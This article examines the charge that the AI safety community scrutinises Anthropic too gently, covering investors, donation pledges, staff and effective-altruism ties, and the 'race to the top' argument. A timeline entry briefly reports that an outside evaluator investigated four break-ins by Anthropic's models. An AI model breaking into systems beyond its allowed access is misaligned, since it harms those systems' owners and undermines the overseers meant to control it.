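# Charges that the AI safety community scrutinizes Anthropic too gently

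## The charge, its versions and the people who make it

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, is a frontier lab, meaning it trains models at or near the highest capability of the day. Since 2021 it has presented itself as the lab that takes AI's dangers most seriously. For much of that time, the outsiders most worried about those dangers believed it. Some took jobs there, some invested, and many considered the company an ally. Critics now argue that this closeness made these people poor judges of what Anthropic did.

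Those outsiders belong to the AI safety community, meaning the researchers, advocacy groups, funders, evaluators and forum writers whose main concern is catastrophic risk from advanced AI, such as the loss of human control over it. The community has no formal membership or agreed policy. Some people in it work on making models safe at AI companies, while others want governments to halt frontier development.

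Many of them came to the subject through effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good and counts AI risk among its main causes. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports that EA took shape about fifteen years ago and has no leader. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that equating EA with AI safety would be false, since global health and development have received much more money for years. A related doctrine, longtermism, holds that the well-being of future generations is a key moral priority. CNN's *Why Anthropic is obsessed with existential risk* (2026) explains that people who accept this and think AI could cause a catastrophe may conclude that the "good guys" had better control the technology.

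Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, led a group of researchers out of OpenAI in 2020 over what he later described as a lack of trust in its chief executive, Sam Altman. Seven former OpenAI employees, including his sister Daniela, founded Anthropic the next year. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), former employees said the founders thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some also said that Altman and Amodei had clashed personally. Most of Anthropic's early staff came from the AI safety community, and many from EA.

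Anthropic has since grown to more than 5,000 employees and, on 19 November 2026, became a public company. The share sale raised $81.3 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, and the company's market value was about $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day of trading. By the end of the month it had slipped closer to $1 trillion, Nolan reported. Anthropic is still a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh the public good against shareholders' interests, and the outside trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of its board. Its leaders still defend their strategy as a "race to the top", in which a safety-minded company at the frontier pushes rivals to raise their standards. On the day of the listing, Amodei told CNBC that the pull between safety and progress was one of the "central tensions at the heart of the company", as quoted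 in WPXI's *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*.

### Three claims inside one complaint

The charge is that the AI safety community criticizes Anthropic later, less often, more mildly or with fewer demands than it criticizes other developers for similar conduct. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, stated it plainly in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* in November 2026. It wrote that Anthropic was racing toward superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human intelligence, yet had received "relatively little criticism from AI safety organizations". It suggested two reasons, the deep ties between the company and the field and a common assumption that Anthropic is the most responsible developer. It added that fear of losing grants or jobs discourages researchers from speaking.

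The charge combines a judgement that criticism of Anthropic was milder than its conduct warranted with a theory of why. A reader can accept part of this and reject the rest. Other critics add a comparison with OpenAI. People who argue about Anthropic tend to treat each of these claims as proof of the next, so it helps to consider them separately.

**One version of the charge is that criticism of Anthropic was too mild for its conduct.** To establish this, a critic needs a record of what Anthropic did, a record of what safety people said about it, and, hardest of all, some idea of what the conduct deserved. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, holds in *Anthropic delenda est* that anyone who tries to build superintelligence without scientific consensus on its safety and the public's consent is doing evil. By that standard, almost everything safety groups have published about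 Anthropic is too mild, and so is most of what they have published about its rivals. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the verdict depends on whether the dangers are ones that Anthropic's methods can solve. Two people could therefore agree on what Anthropic did and what was said about it, and still disagree about whether the criticism was too mild. Both could use the narrower standard of what Anthropic itself promised, because noticing that a lab has loosened its own rule doesn't require a theory of superintelligence.

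**Anthropic was criticized more mildly than OpenAI for similar conduct.** This version alleges a double standard, meaning that people judged similar conduct by the two companies differently for reasons other than the conduct. To support it, a critic must produce pairs of cases, one from each company, that are similar in what happened and in how much outsiders knew, and preferably judged by the same people. Comparing the total criticism of each company is not enough. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Nolan (September 2026) observed that Anthropic had largely escaped public rebukes from departing researchers, most of which fell on OpenAI. This reporter's summary of who got more criticism is consistent with a double standard, but equally consistent with OpenAI having given its staff more to rebuke.

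**Shared ties caused the mildness.** This version of the charge needs evidence that the ties led to the silence. Someone could testify that they held back for fear of losing a grant. A comparison could also help: if the charge is right, people with money, jobs or friends at stake should criticize Anthropic less than people who hold the same views about AI and have nothing at stake. The main rival explanation is that safety people looked at the company and honestly thought it better than the others, although a belief picked up from friends who work there is hard to classify as either honest judgment or an effect of the ties. Some people with the closest ties have also been blunt. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, alignment being the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. He wrote publicly in September 2026 that the company does not yet have a plan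 to solve that problem for superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety also overstates the field's financial dependence on Anthropic when it calls the company's leadership "roughly" the sole funder. A major grantmaker, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gets its money mainly from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who do not run Anthropic.

Each claim can be true without the others. For example, safety people might have criticized Anthropic harshly and OpenAI even more harshly, and ties to Anthropic might have softened one researcher's criticism while twenty others criticized the company strongly.

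### Four measures

Readers can test the claims episode by episode by asking how soon criticism came, how much of it there was, how harsh it was and what the critics demanded.

Speed, volume, harshness and demands can all mislead as measures of scrutiny. Speed should be measured from when outsiders could have known of the conduct, which for a secret contract may be years after the event. The volume of criticism grows with a company's fame and doesn't include private complaints. Harshness varies so much between writers that the fairest comparison is between what one person says about Anthropic and what the same person says about OpenAI. Demands are perhaps the most telling measure, because a critic can sound furious and ask for nothing.

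CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* relayed a Politico report of 16 October 2026 that company representatives had been showing members of Congress a draft federal bill that would override certain state AI laws. Zvi responded after a night's sleep with *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, and by then several policy specialists had read the text. One of them, Ketan Ramakrishnan, called the bill "astonishingly bad". Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, thought it "pretty reasonable" but weaker in key ways than a rival bill already before Congress. The criticism was fast, plentiful and mostly severe, but Zvi's demands were milder. He asked Anthropic to disown the bill, hoped that its employees would ask questions internally, and warned that he would otherwise be "rather cross". He wrote as someone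 who expected people inside the company to listen, a kind of influence that critics of most corporations do not have. Nearly every episode raises the question of whether this influence makes critics more effective or merely more polite.

### Who says that Anthropic gets off lightly

The charge first circulated among people close to Anthropic's natural supporters. In early 2025, after Anthropic released a model that was unusually good at writing software, a contributor to an effective altruism forum asked why a company pushing the frontier forward should get "a pass". The writer guessed that many advocates hoped to work at Anthropic one day, and that a field funded largely by Open Philanthropy might drift toward research and away from campaigning against the labs, but expressed low confidence in the second guess.

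The replies took the premise seriously. Some respondents said that many in the movement think Anthropic is less likely than its rivals to cause a disaster. Others said that Anthropic's staff consider safety a more tractable problem than the questioner does, and think that nobody can study it properly without access to the most advanced models. One suggested that people drawn to EA are temperamentally inclined to prefer quiet technical work to protest. That preference would lead to soft criticism of every lab, including OpenAI, so it cannot explain a double standard.

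A sharper version followed from writers who see much of EA's work on AI risk as, in practice, a talent pipeline for Anthropic. They object to a pattern of mild conversations that produced no change of course over years, more than to any one silence. Their complaint is more about what the community demands of Anthropic than about its tone.

Campaigners for a pause in AI development go further. Elmore argues that Anthropic does the same harm as every other frontier lab and also makes the whole industry harder to oppose by describing itself as a good company. She also says that many people online urge her to go after xAI, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and leave Anthropic alone. If so, that is direct evidence of a double standard among those people, though it comes from her own account. In *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, an interview with Liron Shapira, she called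 the researcher Joe Carlsmith a sellout for joining Anthropic and said that nobody who works there is serious about safety. Shapira belongs to PauseAI US but still pushed back on her habit of diagnosing other people's motives.

People outside the forums make the complaint too. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* reports that Faiz Shakir, an adviser to Senator Bernie Sanders, accused established safety groups of "coziness around AI development". He was speaking of the whole industry, not Anthropic in particular. By late 2026 some prominent safety figures had publicly broken with the company, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic "is absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community".

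### The opposite accusation

President Trump's allies think the same people are conspiring to frighten the public. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who served as the White House's AI czar, has made this charge the longest. According to Freedom Bunker's admiring account, *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he said on a podcast in May 2025 that Amodei exaggerated real concerns to win headlines and had "an agenda". That October he accused Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, of hiding a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending rules to suit the firms they are meant to restrain. Sacks argues that Anthropic wants rules too expensive for smaller rivals to follow, and he has since described organizations tied to EA as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that lobbies for such rules.

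*Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported on a memo that began circulating inside the White House in September 2026, written by a Trump political adviser who does not work there. The adviser claimed that EA "built the AI-doom pipeline" and named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who built EA's network. Anthropic's leaders reject the EA label. Daniela Amodei said in 2025 that she did not identify with the term, though in 2010 her brother was among the first to sign a pledge from the movement's early days to give away at least 10% of one's income.

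Both accusations rest on the same few facts. Daniela Amodei is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving and works at Anthropic. The forum critics think the marriage helps explain why grantees might go easy on the company, and the memo includes it in what it calls "The Anthropic knot". Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, also funds safety groups. Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a partisan newsletter, uses this to argue that the groups which spread a warning from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, cannot be independent voices. It concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing anyone.

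The two camps make nearly the same charge about METR, a nonprofit that measures what frontier models can do and reviews developers' risk reports. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) lists METR's links to EA and concludes that it cannot judge Anthropic fairly. Apart from the word "globalist," a pause campaigner could have written the article.

The theories nonetheless predict different behaviour. If ties to Anthropic discourage criticism, safety groups should say little about its faults. If the groups and the company form one lobby, they should speak out together and want the same laws. The Coxon episode does not fit the lobby theory well. His thread accused Anthropic, along with OpenAI, of gambling with people's lives, weeks before Anthropic hoped to sell shares. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, was one of the first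 advocates to spread it. In October he published a nine-point list of complaints about Anthropic, which drew a long reply from Amodei. Advocates who follow the same subject and one another's accounts would also have shared the thread within minutes without coordinating.

Zvi, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, adds that AI companies, Anthropic especially, discourage their staff from talking about extinction, which counts against the idea that they are running a fear campaign. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged from long experience of corporate spin that Clark and Amodei were sincerely worried. But a company can believe its warnings and still draft rules that suit it, and in February 2026 Anthropic did put $20 million into Public First Action, part of the main political fundraising operation for AI safety, as Transformer's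 *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem* reported. Safety groups could also warn loudly about AI in general while saying little about Anthropic, in which case each accusation would be partly right.

### The episodes in order

- **May 2021:** Tallinn leads Anthropic's first large funding round, and Moskovitz takes part.
- **2023:** Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its own rules on which safeguards it must have before building or releasing more capable models.
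- **March 2024:** Anthropic releases Claude 3, and a dispute begins over whether its leaders had promised not to push the frontier.
- **July 2024:** Anthropic asks for changes to SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor later vetoes.
- **July 2024:** Anthropic acknowledges that some severance agreements barred former staff from disparaging it.
- **July 2025:** A leaked memo shows Amodei defending the pursuit of investment from Gulf states.
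- **September 2025:** Anthropic endorses SB 53, a California transparency law, as The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* reported.
- **February 2026:** Anthropic revises the RSP and drops its promise to pause alone if safeguards fall short.
- **8 September 2026:** Coxon announces his resignation.
- **September 2026:** METR starts an eight-week inquiry into four break-ins by Anthropic's models.
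- **12 September 2026:** Amodei calls for a slower pace and promises embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access much like an employee's.
- **16 October 2026:** Politico reveals Anthropic's draft federal bill.
- **18 November 2026:** The Center for AI Safety publishes a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company".
- **19 November 2026:** Anthropic's shares begin trading while more than 100 people protest outside its headquarters.

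## Investors, shareholdings and donations that link the company to its critics

Anthropic has had financial ties to the AI safety community since its first large funding round. In May 2021 Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who made his fortune from Skype, led a $124 million investment that valued Anthropic at $623 million, according to *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025) in the Estonian business daily Äripäev. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, also invested in that round. Both men were already funding efforts to reduce the risks of AI, so Anthropic's first owners included funders of the people who would later judge the company.

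Tallinn explained why he invested in Semafor's 2023 article *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*. He wanted to "displace money that doesn't care", meaning that each dollar he invested left less room for an investor with no interest in safety. He also feared that one more competitor would speed up development. He didn't take a board seat and argued for giving it to Luke Muehlhauser, a safety researcher at the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. The size of Tallinn's stake is not public, and he says several later funding rounds have diluted it considerably.

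FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange founded by Sam Bankman-Fried, who was then one of EA's biggest donors, later paid $500 million for non-voting shares in Anthropic. Tallinn has pointed out that the company was already well under way by then. FTX collapsed in 2022, after which no safety group could expect a grant from those shares, and a court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud. Fortune (2025) reported that the exchange's administrators sold the stake in 2024 for $884 million and used the proceeds to repay customers.

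Foundations outside EA also bought Anthropic shares. In Observer's *The Case for Investing in Responsible A.I* (2024), leaders of the Ford Foundation and Omidyar Network announced that they had acquired shares along with the Nathan Cummings Foundation. Ford also supports the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigned against the US tax agency's use of facial recognition, and Omidyar funds Humane Intelligence, which works with companies on the safety of their products. If a funder's shareholding makes its grantees cautious about criticizing the company, these groups have the same reason for caution, although they belong to a different tradition of AI criticism.

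### The Moskovitz stake

Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, are Coefficient Giving's main funders, so their Anthropic stake is the most relevant to the charge. They moved it into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. Tuna told Forbes India's *Change agents* that they wanted any large return to go back into philanthropy and hoped to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". The magazine estimated the stake at $500 million in mid-November 2025. The couple have not disclosed which nonprofit holds it.

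The transfer means that they can no longer grow richer when Anthropic does, but the people they fund still have an interest in its success, because a nonprofit that owns Anthropic shares has more to give away when the price rises. In late 2025 this interest was probably small. Moskovitz had about $11 billion and the couple's foundation held roughly $10 billion more, so the Anthropic stake was about 2% of what they had to give. That interest has since grown. If Forbes based its estimate on the $183 billion at which investors valued Anthropic in September 2025, the stake would have been worth about $4 billion at the flotation price, less any dilution.

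### What the founders, the staff and the company have promised

Anthropic's own people have promised far larger sums. The seven co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth, and in March 2026 Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated that this could be worth $37.8 billion. It used a Forbes estimate that each founder held about 1.8% of the company, and the $380 billion valuation from February's funding round. Each stake would be worth $6.84 billion, and 80% of that is just under $5.5 billion, which Transformer rounded down to $5.4 billion before multiplying by seven.

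That estimate is now badly out of date. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* put the founders' pledge at $112 billion in November 2026, based on a flotation price that valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. The pledge had tripled while the valuation had quadrupled, either because new shares had diluted the founders' stakes or because the Forbes figure was too high. The new total implies that each founder holds about 1.3% of the company. By the end of November, Anthropic's valuation had slipped to roughly $1 trillion, at which the pledge would be worth about $75 billion.

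About half of Anthropic's employees take part in a program in which the company matches the shares they pledge to charity, according to The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund*. One employee wrote in an online discussion that they had made a legally binding pledge to give half their equity to registered charities, the maximum the company matches, and expected to donate most of the rest.

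In October 2026 the company added the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, to which it intends to commit 5% of its shares if stockholders approve. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* reported that the board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above an undisclosed baseline. Anthropic has ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political gifts. It had not yet explained how it would govern the fund, who could receive money or when. The fund is a company wholly owned by Anthropic, so it is not subject to the rules that require American foundations to pay out a minimum each year and file public tax returns. In The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude*, Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell University, said that "decision-making stays with the company and transparency is voluntary".

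Anthropic says these commitments cover roughly 20% of its shares. The fund accounts for 5 percentage points, and the founders' $112 billion is about 7.5% of $1.5 trillion. That leaves 7 or 8% for staff pledges and the company's matching shares, so employees may eventually direct about as much money as the founders.

Very little of this fortune could be spent when trading began on 19 November. Staff had already been able to sell some shares. In 2025, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*, the company bought back up to 20% of each eligible person's holding, capped at $2 million. In February 2026 it let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion worth. But many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Anyone who softened their criticism because of these shares in 2025 or 2026 therefore did so mostly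 for money they hoped to receive.

### How expected gifts could soften criticism

These promises can discourage criticism even if nobody at Anthropic asks for silence. Suppose the director of a small AI safety nonprofit must raise money for next year's salaries. She knows that thousands of people who care about her subject will soon be rich, and that nearly all of them work for one company. She might lose their goodwill by publishing a harsh report on that company, but almost certainly not by publishing a mild one. This may influence her even if she never consciously thinks about it. One contributor to an effective altruism forum observed that grantees might hold back even if their funders would never punish them, because the fear of punishment is enough.

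Nonprofits are already planning around this money. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell, which recommends cost-effective charities, to $1 billion because it expected "considerably more future funding for this kind of work". Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told KSL that he had met a couple of Anthropic employees and had tried to be "gentle and slow and respectful" in approaching donors. Laura McGarry, a fundraising consultant, told The New Indian Express that charities with existing relationships with the newly wealthy are best placed to benefit. These charities work on poverty and animals and have little occasion to criticize an AI company, but a safety group that built such relationships with Anthropic employees would be seeking donations from people whose company it is supposed to scrutinize.

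The donors also resemble one another. Transformer found that nearly 30 Anthropic employees had registered for an EA conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. This is weak evidence about how the typical employee will give, since three of them were recruiters and 30 people is a tiny fraction of the workforce. The advisers may matter more, because most Anthropic staff prefer to give through funds, according to someone who helps them donate to animal charities. That person wrote that they lack the time or expertise to choose recipients. For AI safety, Transformer listed Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy, the Astralis Foundation and the Effective Institutions Project as likely channels. A few organizations could therefore end up deciding where thousands of separate donations go.

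Groups that want to stop companies like Anthropic would probably get less. Transformer said it was reasonable to suspect that PauseAI, Evitable and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about AI catastrophe for decades, would receive little. This could make the field gentler without changing anyone's opinion. For example, a field might have ten safety groups of equal size, two of which campaign for a halt. If new donors doubled the budgets of the other eight, the two campaigners' share of the field's spending would fall from 20% to 11%, even though their own budgets stayed the same.

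The 2026 revision of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy recommends that developers have independent bodies review their safety claims, and requires that these bodies have no financial interest in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, noted that the company's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the kind of nonprofit that might do the reviewing. A reviewer that owns no Anthropic shares could therefore still hope for donations from employees who own them.

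Some people in the movement say that the expected wealth is already changing its behaviour. *Reflections on Anthropic and EA* (2026) describes how its author considered leaving EA during the FTX boom and now recognizes the same feelings returning. The author hears about the coming funds daily and believes that many acquaintances spend more time trying to influence Anthropic staff than working out how to do good. The essay is a personal account of ambition and careers, and it gives no example of anyone withholding a criticism. It also praises people in the San Francisco area who directly challenge the labs. A commenter argued that intelligent people corrupted by money would still offer thoughtful reasons for their views, so outsiders would struggle to tell them from people who had sincerely changed their minds.

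### Three replies

Tallinn has said that criticizing someone who fears AI for investing in it is fair if one asks what would happen if everyone in his position did the same. But he argued that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, so venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic without him. He added that his giving grows with his wealth and that the world needs it most if AI advances quickly. This is a reasonable defence of buying the shares, but it does not settle whether owning them affects what he says. Wei Dai, a computer engineer active in the same circles, turned down a chance to invest partly because he did not want to become biased in Anthropic's favour or appear to endorse its plans.

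Tallinn has publicly both praised Anthropic and questioned its work. In 2023 he told Semafor that Anthropic was "way more safety conscious than any of the labs that I've seen". In the same interview he said he was not sure that Anthropic, or anyone, should be building such dangerous systems, and he called for a legal cap on the computing power used to train new models. Few of the company's critics had asked for more. He acknowledged in the same online exchange that he had not been able to turn his Anthropic shares into grants because he could not easily sell them. The money he gave to groups in those years came from his other assets.

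**Anthropic staff deny that equity drives their judgement.** The employee with the binding pledge wrote that the value of their shares hardly enters their mind when they argue internally for things that would cost the company money, and that living in San Francisco and spending time with colleagues distorted their views far more. A reader replied that people are not aware of everything that influences them, and the employee agreed that outsiders had good reason to doubt the claim. A colleague who joined in 2021 said that before starting, he wrote down the events that would make him resign and committed not to count his pay or pledged donations as a reason to stay or keep quiet. Outsiders cannot check either account, and both concern employees, whose incentives differ from those of the nonprofits that might receive their money.

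**Thousands of donors may not act as a bloc.** Some of Anthropic's employees disagree with its leaders, and employees of drug companies give to critics of the drug industry. Much of the money will also go to malaria nets, farmed animals and other causes unrelated to Anthropic's conduct. One founder planned to give first to a savings program for American children.

However, the employee who says that equity doesn't sway them also gave evidence for the other side. They argued that their own shares make little difference because their preferences as a donor closely match those of colleagues with vastly more money. If that is typical, the donors don't need to coordinate to favour the same groups. They could also dominate AI safety funding by giving a small share of their wealth, since 1% of the founders' $112 billion would be more than $1 billion. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which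 Tallinn makes about half of his donations, listed around $41 million in grants for 2024.

The forum writer who made the most careful case against Anthropic money proposed tests of his argument in spring 2026. If he is right, gifts from Anthropic shares should make up more than 40% of AI safety nonprofits' funding within five years, and groups that recommend binding limits on AI companies should grow more slowly than the rest. He said he would be wrong if most of the field's funding came from outside the industry and the field's findings led to binding constraints on Anthropic. These are good tests, but nobody can apply them until Anthropic staff have sold their shares and chosen recipients.

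### Which recipients have spoken out

Coefficient Giving, Moskovitz and Tallinn have been giving money for much longer, and some of their recipients have criticized Anthropic. The clearest case is Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. Transformer disclosed this in an article about whether Anthropic's money would distort the field, and later that year it attacked the company's draft federal bill.

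The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded, organized the 2023 open letter that asked AI developers to pause for six months. Anthropic didn't sign, and Jack Clark said it never signs petitions. Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025) reported that the institute had also received $1 million from Moskovitz and Tuna. But that gift came years before Anthropic existed, and the letter addressed the whole industry, so the case is weak evidence of whether a group would risk a current grant to criticize Anthropic by name.

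Public First Action has a much more direct tie to Anthropic, which gave it $20 million. Anthropic wrote that the group's policies are not for the company's own benefit, since effective governance means more scrutiny of companies like itself. The two already agreed on those policies, including opposition to federal preemption of state AI laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards, so Anthropic could choose the group without needing to change anyone's mind.

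PauseAI US gets no money from Coefficient Giving, the field's largest grantmaker, and is among Anthropic's harshest critics, which fits the theory that funding ties soften criticism. Elmore says that Coefficient Giving does not fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". But the funder may dislike protest as a tactic or think a pause unrealistic. Elmore opposes every frontier lab, so a funder might turn her down to protect any of them, or for reasons unrelated to protecting a lab.

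Many safety nonprofits publish technical research and never criticize any company, so their silence about Anthropic is not evidence of leniency. A group's silence would be suspicious if it took a grant from someone with Anthropic ties, condemned another lab and then ignored similar conduct by Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's general allegation about fear of losing grants is not evidence of such a case.

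The timing also does not fit a simple version of the theory. The founders' pledge tripled in value between March and November 2026, and criticism of Anthropic grew sharper over the same months. Critics might have been harsher still without the money, because the company's conduct gave them more to object to. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, holds 26% of the company, a stake worth about $130 billion at the 2025 restructuring. If the prospect of large gifts were enough to quiet critics, OpenAI should have had some of the same protection. But safety groups have less reason to expect the foundation's money, because they have fewer friends at OpenAI.

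## Shared staff, friendships and the belief in a safer leading lab

Friendship as well as money ties Anthropic to the people who judge it, and the friendships are older than the company. In 2016 Dario Amodei, then an AI researcher at Google, lived in a group house on Delano Avenue in San Francisco with his sister Daniela and her fiancé, Holden Karnofsky, according to a Wall Street Journal account that To Vima republished. Karnofsky had quit a job in finance in 2007 to start GiveWell, according to The Standard, and he later co-founded Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving.

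Dario admired GiveWell from its first years and wrote a guest post for its blog. While he lived with Karnofsky, he was also a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, as was their housemate Paul Christiano, an AI researcher. These details come from a pseudonymous forum post, *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA* (burner2, 2025).

The same ties once extended to OpenAI. Dario joined it in mid-2016 and Daniela followed. Karnofsky, who married Daniela in 2017, sat on OpenAI's board until 2021. By the time the siblings left, their relations with Sam Altman had become so bad that he accused them of plotting against him and they shouted at him in a conference room. Friends in the safety community probably heard this story mostly from the people who left, which could have made them harsher toward OpenAI as much as it made them gentler toward Anthropic.

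Karnofsky helped run Open Philanthropy until July 2023 and then became a visiting scholar at a foreign-policy think tank, according to Open Philanthropy's *Holden Karnofsky is leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*. He joined Anthropic in January 2025. The company did not announce the hire, but a spokesperson confirmed it to Mathews and Goldman (2025), in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband*, and said that he was working on the Responsible Scaling Policy. He had helped decide which safety groups got grants, and those groups would assess the policy.

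EA figures also sat on the Long-Term Benefit Trust. In March 2025 its trustees were Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism, Neil Buddy Shah, a former managing director of GiveWell, and Kanika Bahl, whose charity Evidence Action had long received GiveWell's support. Some of these links are weaker than they look. One forum reader pointed out that Bahl worked in global health before EA existed, and that taking a movement's money doesn't make someone a member of it.

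Jobs connect the EA movement to Anthropic more broadly than marriages or trusteeships do. 80,000 Hours, a careers organization that grew out of EA, has listed Anthropic's vacancies, and Anthropic staff, including recruiters, attend EA conferences. On the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, an Anthropic employee agreed that people who join because of EA are straightforwardly good for the company. Another contributor wanted the movement to drop the job listings and bar Anthropic from its conferences. As long as this recruitment continues, young researchers who might criticize the company also have reason to see it as a future employer.

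### The dispute over EA links

In a Wired profile of Anthropic published in March 2025, Daniela Amodei said "I'm not the expert on effective altruism" and called the label "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, an early employee, said she had met effective altruists at the company but that "it's not a theme of the organization or anything".

Neither answer fit easily with the speaker's own history. Askell was the 67th person to sign effective altruism's giving pledge, and her former husband, William MacAskill, helped found the movement. On their 2017 wedding website, Daniela Amodei and Karnofsky said they were excited about effective altruism and asked guests to donate to charities that GiveWell recommended.

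On 30 March, burner2 set out Anthropic's ties to effective altruism (EA) on the EA Forum. The writer accepted that the Amodeis were free to reject the EA label but thought it dishonest to suggest that the ties were weak, and trusted the company less to be honest when more was at stake. Burner2 suggested that Anthropic could simply say that EA's principles motivate many of its people.

The post scored more than 300, a sign of wide approval, and readers argued about it at length. Nick Laing found it hard to see the claim about not being an expert as anything but a lie. He also speculated that people who had backed Anthropic as the least bad option wanted to keep believing in it after OpenAI had disappointed them. Ben West hoped the company's leaders would acknowledge what they had gained from the movement, but thought citing a wedding website was a low blow. Another reader argued that the journalist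 had printed only 44 words from the two women and that the pledges were more than ten years old. When Holly Elmore told this reader that he had a history of apologetics for Anthropic, he answered that he hardly ever wrote about the company.

This criticism was quick, popular and harsh, which counts against the idea that EA people will not call Anthropic dishonest. But the critics were defending their own movement's reputation, and a community may do that more readily than it attacks a friend's safety record. A commenter called Jason similarly thought that the movement's financial interest in Anthropic could lead it to criticize the company too gently or OpenAI too harshly, but that concern for its own reputation might offset this here. The name "burner2" suggests a throwaway account. The writer may have feared consequences, although people post anonymously for many reasons.

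The company's wording later changed. Daniela Amodei compared her position to overlapping with a political ideology without having an affiliation. Several forum users thought this was more accurate, and one of them attributed the change to the mockery that followed the Wired profile.

### The case for a careful lab at the frontier

Someone with no friends at Anthropic could still go easy on it because they believe in the race to the top, a theory that Amodei restated in October 2026. In a memo from his last weeks at OpenAI, he drew an early version of the distinction behind it, between "market" companies, which try to improve the world by selling products, and "public-good" companies, which research and address the dangers of AI. He thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market.

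Dubach's *Two Anthropics* summarizes the argument that someone will build powerful AI whether or not careful people take part, so safety-minded labs must stay at the frontier. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025, thinks no other argument can justify trying to build superintelligence at present. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he holds that the medical and economic benefits are not worth the current risk to human survival.

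One problem with the belief in a safer leading lab is that it treats other labs' speed as fixed. A forum essay, *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate*, follows eight OpenAI collaborators who went on to found, lead or advise Anthropic, most of whom had worked directly on scaling or releasing GPT-2 and GPT-3. Its author sees no safety breakthrough that could make up for the acceleration they caused. If the essay is right, Anthropic's founders helped create the race they now cite as a reason to compete. However, the author believes that nobody can control advanced AI systems for long, so probably no realistic amount of safety research would have seemed sufficient.

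Every lab can also say that someone else will build advanced AI, and if they all act on that belief, it comes true. Carlsmith considers whether this makes the race a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but all would do better if they all cooperated. He replies that some developers say they would go ahead whatever the others did, so Anthropic's restraint would not lead them to hold back. This is a fair answer to people who want Anthropic to stop alone, but it is not an argument against a law or treaty that binds every developer, which Carlsmith supports.

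**A careful company at the frontier changes what rivals and governments do.** It can set an example for testing, publish evidence of dangerous behaviour in its models and lobby for good laws. Critics reply that rivals also put pressure on Anthropic. Dubach writes that the hope of raising rivals' standards is "colliding with the company Anthropic became". Carlsmith himself distrusts any story in which Anthropic does the right thing at a crippling cost to its business.

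Asked in a podcast interview when Anthropic would halt, Karnofsky said, speaking only for himself, that he would want no part of an AI that could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If its intentions were unclear, his decision would depend on what a pause could achieve. It might shock governments into action, or people might laugh at the "crazy safety doomers" and carry on. His candid answer exposes a weakness in the case for a safer leading lab. Anthropic builds dangerous models partly to have influence, but one of its senior safety staff is unsure that it would have enough when it most needed it.

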